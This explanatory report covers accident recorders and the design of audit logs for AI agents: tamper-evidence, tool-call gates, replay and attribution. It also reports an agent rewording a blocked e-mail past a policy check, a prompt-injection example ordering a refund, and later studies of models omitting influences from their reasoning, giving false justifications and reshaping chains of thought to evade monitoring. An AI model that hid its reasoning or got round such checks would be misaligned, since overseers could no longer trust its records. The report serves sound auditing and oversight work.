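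The Market Access Rule, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, requires brokers with access to an exchange to block orders that exceed credit limits or appear to be mistakes. Brokers must keep direct control of these checks even when the orders come from a client's algorithm.

EU firms and trading venues keep records of every order, including those that the firm changed or cancelled, for five years. Each record identifies the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision. High-frequency traders must keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of universal time so that regulators can put orders from different firms in sequence. RTS 6 also requires firms to record the date and nature of each material change to their software, who made it and who approved it. In the United States, SEC Rule 613 of 2012 created the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central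 database that follows orders in shares and options from firm to firm until someone executes or cancels them. As adopted, the rule requires the database to keep these records for at least five years.

Regulators can often reconstruct the market that a trading algorithm faced, because much of what the algorithm reacts to is other people's orders, which the venues also record. Drone investigators lack this advantage because nobody else records the view from the drone. But the order record doesn't explain why the algorithm bought, and if the signal came from a news feed or a learned component, the market's records may not help.

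### What the records leave out

| Recorder | Inputs | Internal state | Software version | Reason for the decision | Retention | Custodian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flight data recorder** | Flight measurements, pilot's controls | Autopilot mode and targets | Not on the list | No | 25 hours of operation | Airline, or investigators after an accident |
| **Cockpit voice recorder** | Cockpit sound, radio | No | No | Only what the crew say | 2 hours, rising to 25 | Airline, or investigators after an accident |
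| **US crash recorder** | Speed, pedals, sometimes steering | Sometimes brake and stability systems | Not on the list | No | 5 seconds, rising to 20, saved after a crash | Vehicle owner or lessee |
| **Automated-driving recorder (UN 157)** | No | Whether the system was in control | Yes | A category for some events | Until newer events overwrite it | Held in the vehicle, with access under national law |
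| **EU trading records** | Orders, but not the signals behind them | Status of each order | History of changes | Which algorithm, but not why | 5 years | Firm and trading venue |

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents in engineering, lists what accountability requires of a system, including tamper-evident logs, traceable use of tools, recorded versions of the policies in force, ways for people to override the system and clear boundaries of responsibility. The automated-driving recorder and the EU trading records partly meet these requirements. But none of the recorders in the table has to keep what a learned component detected, how confident it was or which possibilities it rejected.

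For the delivery drone, this gap would affect who answers for the injury. Suppose it carried the equivalent of every recorder in the table. Investigators would know when the motor failed, when the software began an emergency landing, which version was running and how the drone descended. They still could not choose between three explanations:

- The network never detected the cyclist.
- The network detected the cyclist, but the landing software discarded the detection as unreliable.
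- The cyclist came into view after the network had processed its last image.

In the first case, investigators would look at whoever trained the network, and in the second, at whoever set the threshold for discarding detections. In the third, the components may all have worked as designed, and investigators would ask why the design let the drone commit itself so early.

### The ethical black box

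Roboticists have proposed a recorder that would fill some of this gap. Alan Winfield's *Autonomous Systems and Safety* starts from the principle that it should always be possible to find out why an autonomous system made a decision. He considers this impossible for neural networks, and in reply to a reader he pointed out that freezing a network before certification doesn't make it less opaque.

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder to continuously store sensor readings and relevant internal states. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues turned this into a draft open standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). It describes a device or software module that securely records what the robot sensed, what its motors did and what its control software decided. Social robots, such as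 those that assist elderly people at home, work close to the public, so the team expects them to have more accidents than industrial robots in cages. Their project, RoboTIPS, planned to test the idea in staged accidents, with volunteers as victims, witnesses and investigators. Such trials can show whether investigators can use the record, but they reveal little about how often a commercial robot would produce a complete one.

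An ethical black box on the drone might have stored the entry "grass, clear, 97%" together with the objects detected in the same image. That would probably be enough to choose between the three explanations. It would not explain why the network missed the cyclist, because the network outputs only a score. The word "ethical" refers to the purpose of the record, and the box does not check whether a decision was right.

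Winfield also led the work on IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard that makes transparency measurable. It defines separate levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Separate levels are useful because a bystander may only need to know that a machine is recording, while an investigator needs the recording itself. A buyer or regulator can use the standard to specify a level and check whether a product reaches it, but the standard does not require anyone to demand a high one.

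### Could a recorder keep everything?

Manufacturers could object that storing all of a network's input would cost too much and intrude on too many people's privacy. A rough estimate shows that the cost objection is strong for images but weak for the network's output. The table gives the data volume for 25 hours, the length of recording that airliners must keep.

| Data | Assumption | Volume |
|---|---|---|
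| **Flight parameters** | 88 values of 2 bytes, four times a second | 63 MB |
| **Network output** | 100 possible objects per image, 80 bytes each, 10 images a second | 7.2 GB |
| **Cockpit sound** | 4 uncompressed channels, 16,000 samples a second, 2 bytes each | 11.5 GB |
| **Compressed video** | 1 camera, 5 megabits a second | 56 GB |
| **Uncompressed images** | 1 camera, 1920 × 1080 pixels, 3 bytes each, 10 images a second | 5.6 TB |

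A list of everything the network evaluated, including the objects it rejected, would take less space than the uncompressed sound from a cockpit. Uncompressed images from one camera would take nearly 90,000 times as much space as the flight parameters, and those from a vehicle with eight cameras would take 45 TB.

Compressed video is much smaller, but compression discards detail, so a network may produce a different output from the compressed image than from the original. If investigators have the exact images and software version, they can rerun a fixed network and recover everything it calculated, including values nobody recorded.

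Engineers could copy car recorders by keeping only the last 20 seconds of uncompressed images, or about 1.2 GB for one camera. But a crash can cut off the battery, so a car's recorder relies on capacitors for enough power to move its data into permanent memory. Manufacturers told NHTSA that they might need larger capacitors just for the 20 seconds of speed, braking and similar readings. Saving the images at 100 MB a second would take another 12 seconds. Writing them to permanent memory throughout the journey would avoid this delay, but repeated rewriting wears out flash memory.

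A short recording would also intrude less on the people a drone films. The pilots who objected to longer voice recordings knew about the microphone and had unions to represent them, whereas people in their gardens have no say in what a passing drone films. If the drone overwrites its images every 20 seconds, most of what it films disappears, but someone has to decide which events make the drone save its images. If only a hard impact counts, a drone that misses a cyclist by a few centimetres will erase the evidence before anyone knows there was something to investigate.

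## What must the log of an AI agent contain, and what makes it trustworthy?

AI agents are easier to record than drones because they act through tool calls, which are text requests to run a command, query a database or send a message. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports tests of a log for agents in which each entry took up 512 bytes. At that size, 100,000 actions fit into about 51 MB, which is less than an airliner's flight parameters for 25 hours. Developers still have to choose which details each entry needs and give outsiders a reason to trust the log.

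Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, use the example of an agent that works for a company. It reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an e-mail and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient reports that the e-mail disclosed information it should not have. An auditor's verdict on this e-mail has five parts, which Nian and colleagues write as

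V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action, c is its context, ν is the finding on whether it complied with a stated rule, r is the responsible component or chain of components and people, and σ is whatever protects the record from alteration.

### Five conditions for a verdict

Each part of the verdict depends on the log meeting a condition. The need to record context is probably the easiest to overlook. In a fuller version of the example, a policy check blocked the agent's first e-mail. The agent changed the text and tried again, and a person approved the second version. An auditor who sees only the database query and the final e-mail can't tell whether the agent did its job normally or found a way around the block.

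Suppose this run consists of six relevant actions in four phases: (1) the query and the request to the outside service, (2) the blocked attempt, (3) the second attempt and its approval, and (4) the sending. An ordinary log might store only the query, the request and the sending, with the time, tool and result of each but not the arguments, which for an e-mail are the address and the text. The company has two rules, one requiring approval and one forbidding e-mails at night.

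| Condition | Auditor's question | Main measures | This log |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action recoverability** | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the log | 3 of 6 |
| | | Share of necessary details kept for each recorded action | 3 of 4 |
| **Lifecycle coverage** | In what context? | Share of phases visible | 2 of 4 |
| | | Steps in the missing phases | 3 |
| **Policy checkability** | Did it comply? | Share of rules the log can decide | 1 of 2 |
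| **Responsibility attribution** | Who was responsible? | Share of actions traceable to the person who started the task | 0 of 6 |
| **Evidence integrity** | Can the record be trusted? | Scale from 0 (no protection) to 3 (signed) | 0 |

Nian and colleagues also measure the time to detect a violation, how far back the chain of responsibility goes on average, and the time to check the log's integrity. These describe how convenient an audit is, while the measures in the table determine whether one is possible. The log passes if each measure in the table reaches a threshold that the deployment sets for itself.

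The paper gives no guidance on choosing the thresholds, and averages can mislead. If a log captures 99% of 1,000 actions, the ten missing actions could include the harmful one. The first measure, the share of actions in the log, is also hard to calculate because it requires the total number of actions, including those the log missed. Testers can count them in a trial run, but after a real incident the log may be the only source, leaving no way to count the missing actions.

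### When a rule cannot be decided

When an auditor checks a log against the rule that e-mails with customer data need prior approval, the result is comply, violate, or undecidable (⊥). If the log entries have no field for who approved a message, the result is ⊥, however many events the company has stored.

Nian and colleagues state this as a proposition. Let L be the log, π the rule and F_π the set of fields that the rule requires. Let S_π be the steps whose entries could help to decide it, here the sending of the e-mail and any approval before it. Then

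if some field f in F_π is missing from the entries for every step in S_π, then π(L) = ⊥

The rule can be decided only if the log entries together supply every field it requires. If no entry supplies a required field f, the entries together don't supply it either, so adding more entries in the same format would not make the rule decidable.

They admit that this is "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from the meaning of "required". Suppose the rule also forbids sending customer data outside the company. An auditor who finds an outside address in the log can report a violation without knowing anything about approval. The proposition therefore covers only fields without which an auditor can reach neither verdict. It is still a useful warning to designers, who fix the log's format long before anyone knows which e-mail will cause trouble.

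An empty field is also different from a missing one. If the software always fills in an approval field when someone approves, a blank is evidence that nobody did. Without the field, a reader can't tell whether anyone approved. Phases raise the same problem. If a log shows no approval phase, there may have been no approval, or nobody may have recorded it. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase, but regard the problem as open.

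All this applies to rules that a program can check. "Do not disclose information that could identify the customer" is a different kind of rule, because even when a complete log supplies the text of the e-mail, someone has to judge whether it could identify the customer.

Bindschaedler and colleagues propose an entry with eight fields for each action. For the e-mail, they might read as follows.

| Field | Invented entry |
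|---|---|
| **Intent** | The model proposed sending this text to this address |
| **Policy evaluation** | Customer-data rule, version 12: ask a person |
| **Human approval** | J. Kim, 10:42, with the question Kim was shown |
| **Execution** | The exact command that the e-mail program received |
| **Effects** | The mail server accepted the message |
| **Context provenance** | Which customer records the agent had read, and whether this was a test system or the live one |
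| **Code provenance** | Versions of the agent, its tools and its add-ons |
| **Delegation provenance** | Request from a sales agent, limited to one customer |

The recorder logs intent and execution separately because the command that runs may differ from the one the model proposed. The policy field records the version of the rule, so a company can't justify an old e-mail by citing a rule it rewrote afterwards. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because reasoning traces vary between providers and contracts may forbid storing them.

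Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a simulated attack, the team looked for the safety check that had examined a destructive command. A text search returned 79 matches, including the correct one, while a search of the policy field returned only the correct one. But the team planted the failure and wrote the queries itself, and it compared its format with plain text logs, not with a commercial monitoring product.

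### A gate that writes the record

The best moment to fill in these fields is just before a tool call runs, when the proposed action, the rule and the decision are all available. Aegis, a gate that members of Nian's team built, sits between the language model and its tools:

1. The model proposes a tool call, and the gate extracts all the text from its arguments.
2. The gate scans the text for signs of danger and applies the company's rules.
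3. It allows the call, blocks it, or holds it until a person decides.
4. It records the tool, the arguments, the output, the time and the decision, and signs the record.

This is runtime assurance with an easy fallback, because an agent that is not allowed to send an e-mail can usually wait. The gate also meets Medsker and Virmani's requirement that tool calls be logged as they execute.

Nian and colleagues report that the gate added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, and 23.1 milliseconds or less in 99% of them. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the delay. The gate blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set, including attempts to steal data and to use tools without permission. It raised a false alarm on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

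The delay is the most convincing of these figures. Even if the 48 attacks were a random sample, catching all of them would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6% at 95% confidence. They were not, and an attacker who knows the gate will look for calls that its rules miss. The gate raised false alarms on six of 500 harmless calls, but agents can make thousands of calls in a single task, and 5,000 harmless calls would produce 60 false alarms at that rate. The harmless calls were also fairly routine, such as database queries and file reads, and an agent that sends e-mails to customers all day might set off more false alarms.

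The gate's record is weakest on responsibility because it identifies the component that made a call and its session, but not the full chain of requests that led to the call. If one agent passes a task to a second, which picks an add-on that calls an outside service, the record may show only the second agent's call. An auditor would then know which agent fetched the data but not who had asked for it.

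It is hard to say how many existing agents could pass an audit. Nian and colleagues scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects with Agent Audit, another tool from the same group, and found 617 security problems. The tool rated 44% of them critical, and about 64% involved tools that accept input from the language model without checking it. The argument that a system with such weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records is plausible, but the scan did not examine any records, so it doesn't show whether security problems and poor logs occur together.

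The count is also uncertain because some of the 617 findings may be false positives. When the team ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can control a user's files and programs, it produced 680 findings, and automatic sorting dismissed 615 of them as probable false positives. Most of those concerned privileges that OpenClaw grants its extensions on purpose, so the share of false positives may be different in the six projects. The scanner placed 134 of the 617 findings in its highest confidence level.

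Nian and colleagues acknowledge that all of this evidence comes from their own tools. They have not yet taken a deployed agent through a complete audit, from incident to verdict, and they did not examine commercial systems, whose logs may be better than their public code suggests.

### What a hash chain proves

Even a complete log is poor evidence if the company can edit it after the complaint arrives. Most protection against such edits starts with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 32-byte fingerprint. Changing one letter of the input changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

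In a hash chain, each entry e contains the fingerprint H of the entry before it:

eᵢ.prev = H(eᵢ₋₁)

Suppose entry 57 shows that the agent sent the e-mail without approval, and an employee later changes it to "approved". The fingerprint of entry 57 no longer matches the one stored in entry 58. The employee can update entry 58 to match, but this changes the fingerprint of entry 58, which then no longer matches the one stored in entry 59, and so on to the end of the log.

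Someone who controls the whole log can quickly recompute its hashes after changing an entry, because hash functions are public and require no secret key. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder needs about 48 microseconds to write an entry, so a computer working at that speed could rewrite 100,000 entries in about five seconds. The forged chain would contain no errors. Checking a hash chain proves that the entries match a particular final fingerprint, so it exposes a forgery only if someone has kept the original fingerprint where the forger can't change it.

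A digital signature makes a log harder to forge because signing requires a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Nian and colleagues put signed logs at the top of their integrity scale, above hash chains, logs that only allow additions, and logs with no protection. A signature stops outsiders and employees who lack the key, but the company can still rewrite its log and sign it again. Even a log at the highest level of the scale can therefore depend on the honesty of the company under investigation.

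Fingerprints cannot reveal an action that was never logged. One OpenClaw add-on contained an instruction to download a program from the internet and run it immediately. A gate might record that command, but it would not record what the program did next. In principle, special hardware could prove to an outsider that the company was running an unmodified gate. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this for future work and warn that it would not rule out every way to bypass the gate.

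A chain also does not make an entry true. If the software writes "approved" when nobody approved, the chain preserves the false statement. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore recommend that approvers sign the specific action they approve. An intruder who takes over the computer can write any entries from then on, and the chain protects only the entries from before the intrusion. An attacker may also be able to distort entries without taking over the computer. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, lists log entries distorted by attacker-controlled content among the risks of such agents.

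### Where to keep the last fingerprint

Agent Flight Recorder regularly deposits a fingerprint on a public blockchain, a shared database whose copies are held by many computers, so that no single party can quietly change it. The recorder first groups the entries, for example in hundreds. It combines their fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one fingerprint remains, the root M of what is known as a Merkle tree. With about seven intermediate fingerprints, an auditor can confirm that one entry belongs to a group of 100 without seeing the other 99. The recorder then links each group t to the one before it:

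Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

The symbol ‖ joins the two values end to end. The company publishes Rₜ and a pointer to the previous deposit, but none of the log's content. If it later removes a whole group, the next deposit will not match.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions and checked which layer noticed.

| Tampering | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Both, with blockchain deposits |
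|---|---|---|---|
| **Edit an entry** | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| **Delete an entry** | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| **Change the order** | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Keep two different versions** | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed edits and deletions at the end of the log, because no later entry held a fingerprint to compare. It also could not detect a company that shows one version of the log to a customer and another to a regulator, since each version is internally consistent. The 90% figure implies that the simulated forger did not recalculate the later fingerprints. A forger who did would have gone undetected by the chain at every position, and by the Merkle tree too if its roots were on the same computer. Detecting such a forger depends mainly on the deposit outside the company's control.

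Entries remain exposed until the next deposit, and more frequent deposits cost more. The figures in the table are for an assumed 100,000 actions at one per second. The team measured the computation on a test network and assumed prices for it.

| Entries per deposit | Time exposed | Cost on a low-fee network | Cost on Ethereum's main network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
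| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

The price is therefore no obstacle on a low-fee network, but the blockchain may not be necessary. The company could instead send the fingerprint to a timestamping service, which signs it together with the time, to a transparency log (a public list that only allows additions), or even to the customer. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a company checking its own agents can manage with a hash chain and storage that does not allow overwriting, and that partners who have agreed on an auditor may find the other services cheaper and simpler than a blockchain.

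The case for a blockchain is strongest when two companies' agents have dealt with each other, something has gone wrong, and the companies never agreed on whom to trust. Even then, they need to know which blockchain account belongs to each company's recorder. Somebody also has to notice if the deposits stop, because a company can delay a deposit while it decides what the log should contain. The blockchain holds only fingerprints, so if the company loses the log, the deposit proves that a log existed but not what was in it. The experiments compared the recorder only with weaker versions of itself, so its advantage over timestamps and transparency logs has been argued for but not measured.

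### Recovering authorship without a log

Logs also get lost for ordinary reasons, such as when someone copies an agent's answer into an e-mail or a report without the record of which agent wrote which part. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides this information in the text. While each agent writes, the software slightly shifts the agent's word choices in a pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor with the keys can later use the patterns to work out where one agent stopped and another began.

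In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) to the right agent. In a harder test that removed all agent identifiers, its score for identifying agents fell to 21% to 24%, while other methods scored at most about 4%. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time. The other methods scored far below that, so the measure is probably stricter than a simple count of correct answers, but 24% is still a weak basis for blaming anyone. The tests also did not include an opponent who rewrites the text to destroy the pattern.

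The method works only if someone builds in the patterns before the agents write anything. It can help show which agent wrote the sentence that disclosed the customer's data, but not who approved the e-mail, because an unrecorded approval leaves no pattern in the text.

### Who keeps the log, and who can read it

In May 2026, AI developers, academics and government institutes met in Singapore, and the guidance that followed divides up the work of logging. An agent's developer builds the logging system, which should capture inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and traces of the agent's reasoning, such as the plans it rejected. The developer also gives users a way to see what the agent did for them. The company that deploys the agent adapts the logging to its own use, protects the log against tampering and monitors it for signs of trouble. Where several agents work together,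 whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep their logs consistent, including across companies.

Including reasoning traces conflicts with Agent Flight Recorder, which leaves them out. Whether a trace is good evidence of why an agent acted is a separate question. The division of labour also creates a conflict of interest. In the e-mail case, the deploying company would be responsible for protecting a log that might show it broke its own rule. A deposit with an outsider would reduce this conflict. Cooperation between companies is harder to arrange, because each may hold part of the record and not want to show it to the others. Nian and colleagues say it is still an unsolved problem how such companies could reach a joint verdict without any of them seeing the whole record.

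A log that can settle the e-mail case also contains the customer's data, possibly including the information that the e-mail disclosed. An intruder could steal any additional copy of that data. Keeping such copies is also hard to reconcile with the principle of data minimization in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Nian and colleagues mention redaction, encryption and selective recording as possible remedies, but do not establish which would leave enough evidence for an audit.

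Bindschaedler and colleagues propose a chain that contains only fingerprints and basic details such as the tool's name and the time. The content of each entry is stored elsewhere, encrypted with its own key. The recorder derives a key for each group of entries from a master secret, and the key for each entry from the group's key. A company can therefore give an auditor the keys to three entries out of a thousand, and the auditor can check that the decrypted text matches the fingerprints in the chain. This works as long as the company cooperates and the auditor accepts its choice of entries. If a court orders the company to hand over a group's key, every entry in that group becomes readable.

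Deleting data is harder because removing an entry would break the chain. The company can instead destroy the entry's key and leave the fingerprint in place, but anyone with the group's key can recalculate the entry's key, and anyone with the master secret can recalculate the group's key. To erase one customer's data for good, the company would also have to destroy the master secret, after re-encrypting everything it wants to keep. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this would satisfy the GDPR, partly because the remaining details might still be linked to a person.

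If the customer whose data leaked asks for erasure and the company complies before the audit, the chain will still prove that the agent sent an e-mail at 10:42 and that an entry about it exists, but nobody will be able to tell from the log what the e-mail disclosed.

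## Can a system's own explanation show why it acted?

Suppose the e-mail agent's log includes its reasoning, as the Singapore guidance recommends, and just before sending the e-mail, the agent wrote, "The recipient is the customer's accountant, so the account number can go in." This is a plausible explanation for the disclosure, but an auditor needs to know whether that reasoning caused it.

The usual test is whether the decision would have been different without the supposed cause. If the agent would have sent the same e-mail to a stranger, it did not send it because the recipient was the accountant. A log can mislead in the same way, as the recorded weights would for Khan and Yairi's aircraft, because it would have chosen the lake under any of them.

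An auditor may have up to four kinds of evidence about a decision.

| Evidence | What it can show | What remains to be checked |
|---|---|---|
| **Logged rule** | Which written instruction led to the action | Whether the rule's inputs were correct |
| **Feature attribution** | How far each input moved a score | Whether the input was true and ought to count |
| **Replay with one change** | Whether the decision depended on that input | Whether the replayed system matches the original |
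| **Written reasoning** | What text the model produced before acting | Whether the text reflects what influenced the action |

A logged rule is very good evidence when the software only follows that rule. If the delivery drone has an explicit rule to land when a motor fails, an investigator can read the code and confirm that this rule and this fault lead to a landing. Khan and Yairi would also record which rule settled a conflict between a fault alert and an ethics alert, and how severe each alert was. But two rules can apply at once. If a low battery would also have made the drone land, repairing the motor would not have prevented the landing. The rule also doesn't explain why the drone landed on the grass, because a neural network chose the grass and has no such rule to log.

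### Dividing a score between its inputs

For learned components, engineers often use feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the model's output. Khan and Yairi propose storing an attribution with each decision and name two common methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one decision. SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work.

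Suppose the drone's software calculates a diversion score from the wind and the GPS position, and diverts if the score exceeds 0.5. To see what each reading contributed, engineers replace it with a typical value and recalculate. The score is 0.1 with both readings replaced, 0.4 with only the actual wind reading, 0.2 with only the actual GPS reading, and 0.9 with both actual readings. Together the two readings add 0.8, but the contribution of each depends on which one the engineers restore first.

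| Order | Wind adds | GPS adds |
|---|---|---|
| Wind, then GPS | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |
| GPS, then wind | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.5** | **0.3** |

The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders, and the values always add up to the total, here 0.8.

These numbers do not show whether the readings were true or whether they should have affected the decision. If a faulty receiver placed the drone 200 metres from its real position, the software would calculate the same scores from the false reading, including 0.3 for GPS. Wind would still receive 0.5 even if wind of this strength were no reason to divert under the operator's manual. An investigator needs a second source of position to find the GPS fault, and the manual to find the breach of procedure.

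The Shapley values can also hide what would have prevented the diversion. The score would have been 0.2 without the wind reading and 0.4 without the GPS reading. Both are below 0.5, so the diversion depended on both readings. Someone who concluded from the Shapley values that the wind was mostly to blame could overlook a GPS fault that was just as necessary.

The attributions also depend on the choice of typical values. Suppose the engineers use a stronger typical wind, which raises the score to 0.3 with neither reading and to 0.7 with GPS alone. Wind then receives 0.15 and GPS 0.45, although nothing about the flight has changed. An attribution in a log is therefore hard to interpret unless the log also includes the typical values.

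Calculating exact Shapley values takes four scores for two inputs but about a million for 20, so engineers can only estimate them for most models. Khan and Yairi warn that SHAP may be too slow to run on board and suggest explaining only safety-critical decisions. Investigators could do the calculation after the accident if they still had the model and its inputs.

### Running the decision again

If investigators have the model and its inputs, they can also test a cause directly. They run the system again, check that it repeats its decision, then change one input and see whether the decision changes. For the drone, they could correct the GPS position and see whether the software still diverts. They have to choose the change carefully. If they set the wind to zero but leave the drone tilted against it, the software receives a combination of inputs that it would not meet in normal flight, and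 its response may not help explain the original decision.

An exact replay needs the same model version, inputs, settings and random seed, the number the software uses to generate its random choices. For agents, *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) adds the prompt, the tool definitions, the stopping rule and the state of the environment. It also warns that using the same seed does not guarantee the same result. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder that offers an "exact" replay mode only when the weights, software, data and environment are the same, and recommends this mode for models that a company runs itself.

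A component that keeps learning while in use may make this impossible. If the drone's network adjusts its weights during the flight, the version that chose the grass exists only until the next adjustment. Investigators would need a copy of the weights from that moment, or a record detailed enough to repeat every adjustment. A network with ten million weights of four bytes each takes up 40 MB, so the drone could easily save a copy before each flight, but not after every adjustment if there were thousands.

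A company that rents its language model from an outside provider has no copy of the weights, and the provider can update or withdraw the model. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) explains why even an unchanged model may give different outputs for the same input. Computers round the results of additions, so the order in which they add numbers affects the last digits. In a shared service, the calculation can vary with the number of requests the provider processes together. A tiny difference can change one word of the output, and then everything that follows. Shah found that a model on a local computer replayed exactly when it had a fixed seed and handled one request at a time. *Pollard* (2026) describes repeated runs of rented models as "new stochastic experiments rather than exact replays".

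*The Log is the Agent* (2026) avoids the problem by recording every response from the model and its tools and reusing them during a replay. This reproduces the original run and lets engineers check the rest of the software. The replay can't show what the model would have written if one input had been different, because nobody recorded a response to the changed input.

If the provider still offers the same version, investigators can run it many times and compare frequencies. Suppose the agent discloses the account number in 80 of 100 replays, but in only 10 of 100 when investigators remove the accountant's name from the records. Ignoring sampling error, at most 10 of the 80 disclosures would have happened anyway, so the probability that the real disclosure depended on the name is at least

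(0.80 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 87.5%

This would be strong evidence, although it is weaker than an exact replay and assumes that the model has not changed.

Shah uses repeated runs to find the step at which an agent went wrong. In one example, a customer's message contains an instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Issuing the refund only carried out a decision the agent had already made, so that step should not be blamed. Shah's program keeps everything before a given step and has the model redo the run from that step many times. Rerunning from an early step also lets the model choose all the later steps again, so an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. The program therefore selects the last step at which a new choice still clearly changes the outcome.

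When a failure needs two bad steps, the program divides the effect between them using Shapley values. In an artificial case with a known answer, it assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two relevant steps and about zero to an irrelevant one. The method has so far passed only artificial tests, and it can't safely rerun tools with real effects, such as sending money. Having a language model read the transcript is much less reliable. On a benchmark of agent failures that Shah cites, the best such method identified the responsible step only about 14% of the time.

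### How often does written reasoning mention the cause?

Many language models produce intermediate text, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer or act. This text appeals to auditors because it is already in words and they don't have to replay the decision. Researchers can test whether a trace mentions what influenced an answer by deliberately introducing an influence.

In April 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave two models test questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). The researchers also rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the reasoning then mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time and often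 contained a false justification for the answer.

Young repeated the basic experiment on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and again with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer, for a total of 41,832 runs. If the answer changed to the hinted one, Young counted the hint as an influence. Another language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The sixth hint, which only reordered the answer options, changed too few of the models' answers to include in the comparison.

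| Hint | Influenced answers | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A tag in the question gives this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorized access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

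The average rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models were not consistently better. Rates were lowest when the influence was an earlier answer or an expert's opinion, both of which an office agent is likely to encounter every day.

The percentages depend heavily on the judge. A second method, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models, gave an average of 82.6%. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3%, compared with 53.9% from the main judge, probably in part because it accepted any matching phrase, while the main judge checked whether the reasoning relied on the hint. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its 2025 result. Young suggests that the hints may have been more explicit, the judge may have been more lenient, or the provider may have updated the model. Each model answered each question without a hint only once,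 so some of the changes in answers may have been due to chance.

A rougher keyword count found hints acknowledged in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For one model, the figures were 93% and 0%. An auditor who receives only the agent's final message may miss an influence that the full trace mentions.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these experiments confuse an incomplete explanation with a false one. A model's calculation involves a great many numbers, and a short text has to leave most of it out. When they replaced the text of traces that failed the hint test with an ellipsis, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, so the reasoning had affected those answers even though it left out the hint. They also generated repeated traces for the same question. For one small model, the chance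 that at least one of 16 traces mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90%. It stayed below 50% for the other two models, and extra attempts made little difference for hints in tags or visual marks.

An omission does not make the rest of a trace false, but that is of limited help to an auditor, who has only one trace from the incident and may be looking for the influence it omits.

### Newer models are harder to monitor

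In March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. There is more reason to trust a model's written reasoning if the model can't easily reshape it on request. By September, that finding was much less reassuring. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model's "monitorability has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol", its predecessor, and calls for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. The model's system card describes the decrease as "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

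Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that in one set of tests, GPT-5.5 altered its reasoning as instructed only 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, while Astra managed it in 60.9% of cases. The tests measured what Astra can do when asked, not how often it does this in ordinary use. OpenAI also reports that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor.

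A short trace may also leave out most of the work behind a decision if the model can solve hard problems without writing down its steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how hard a maths problem models could solve this way. Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

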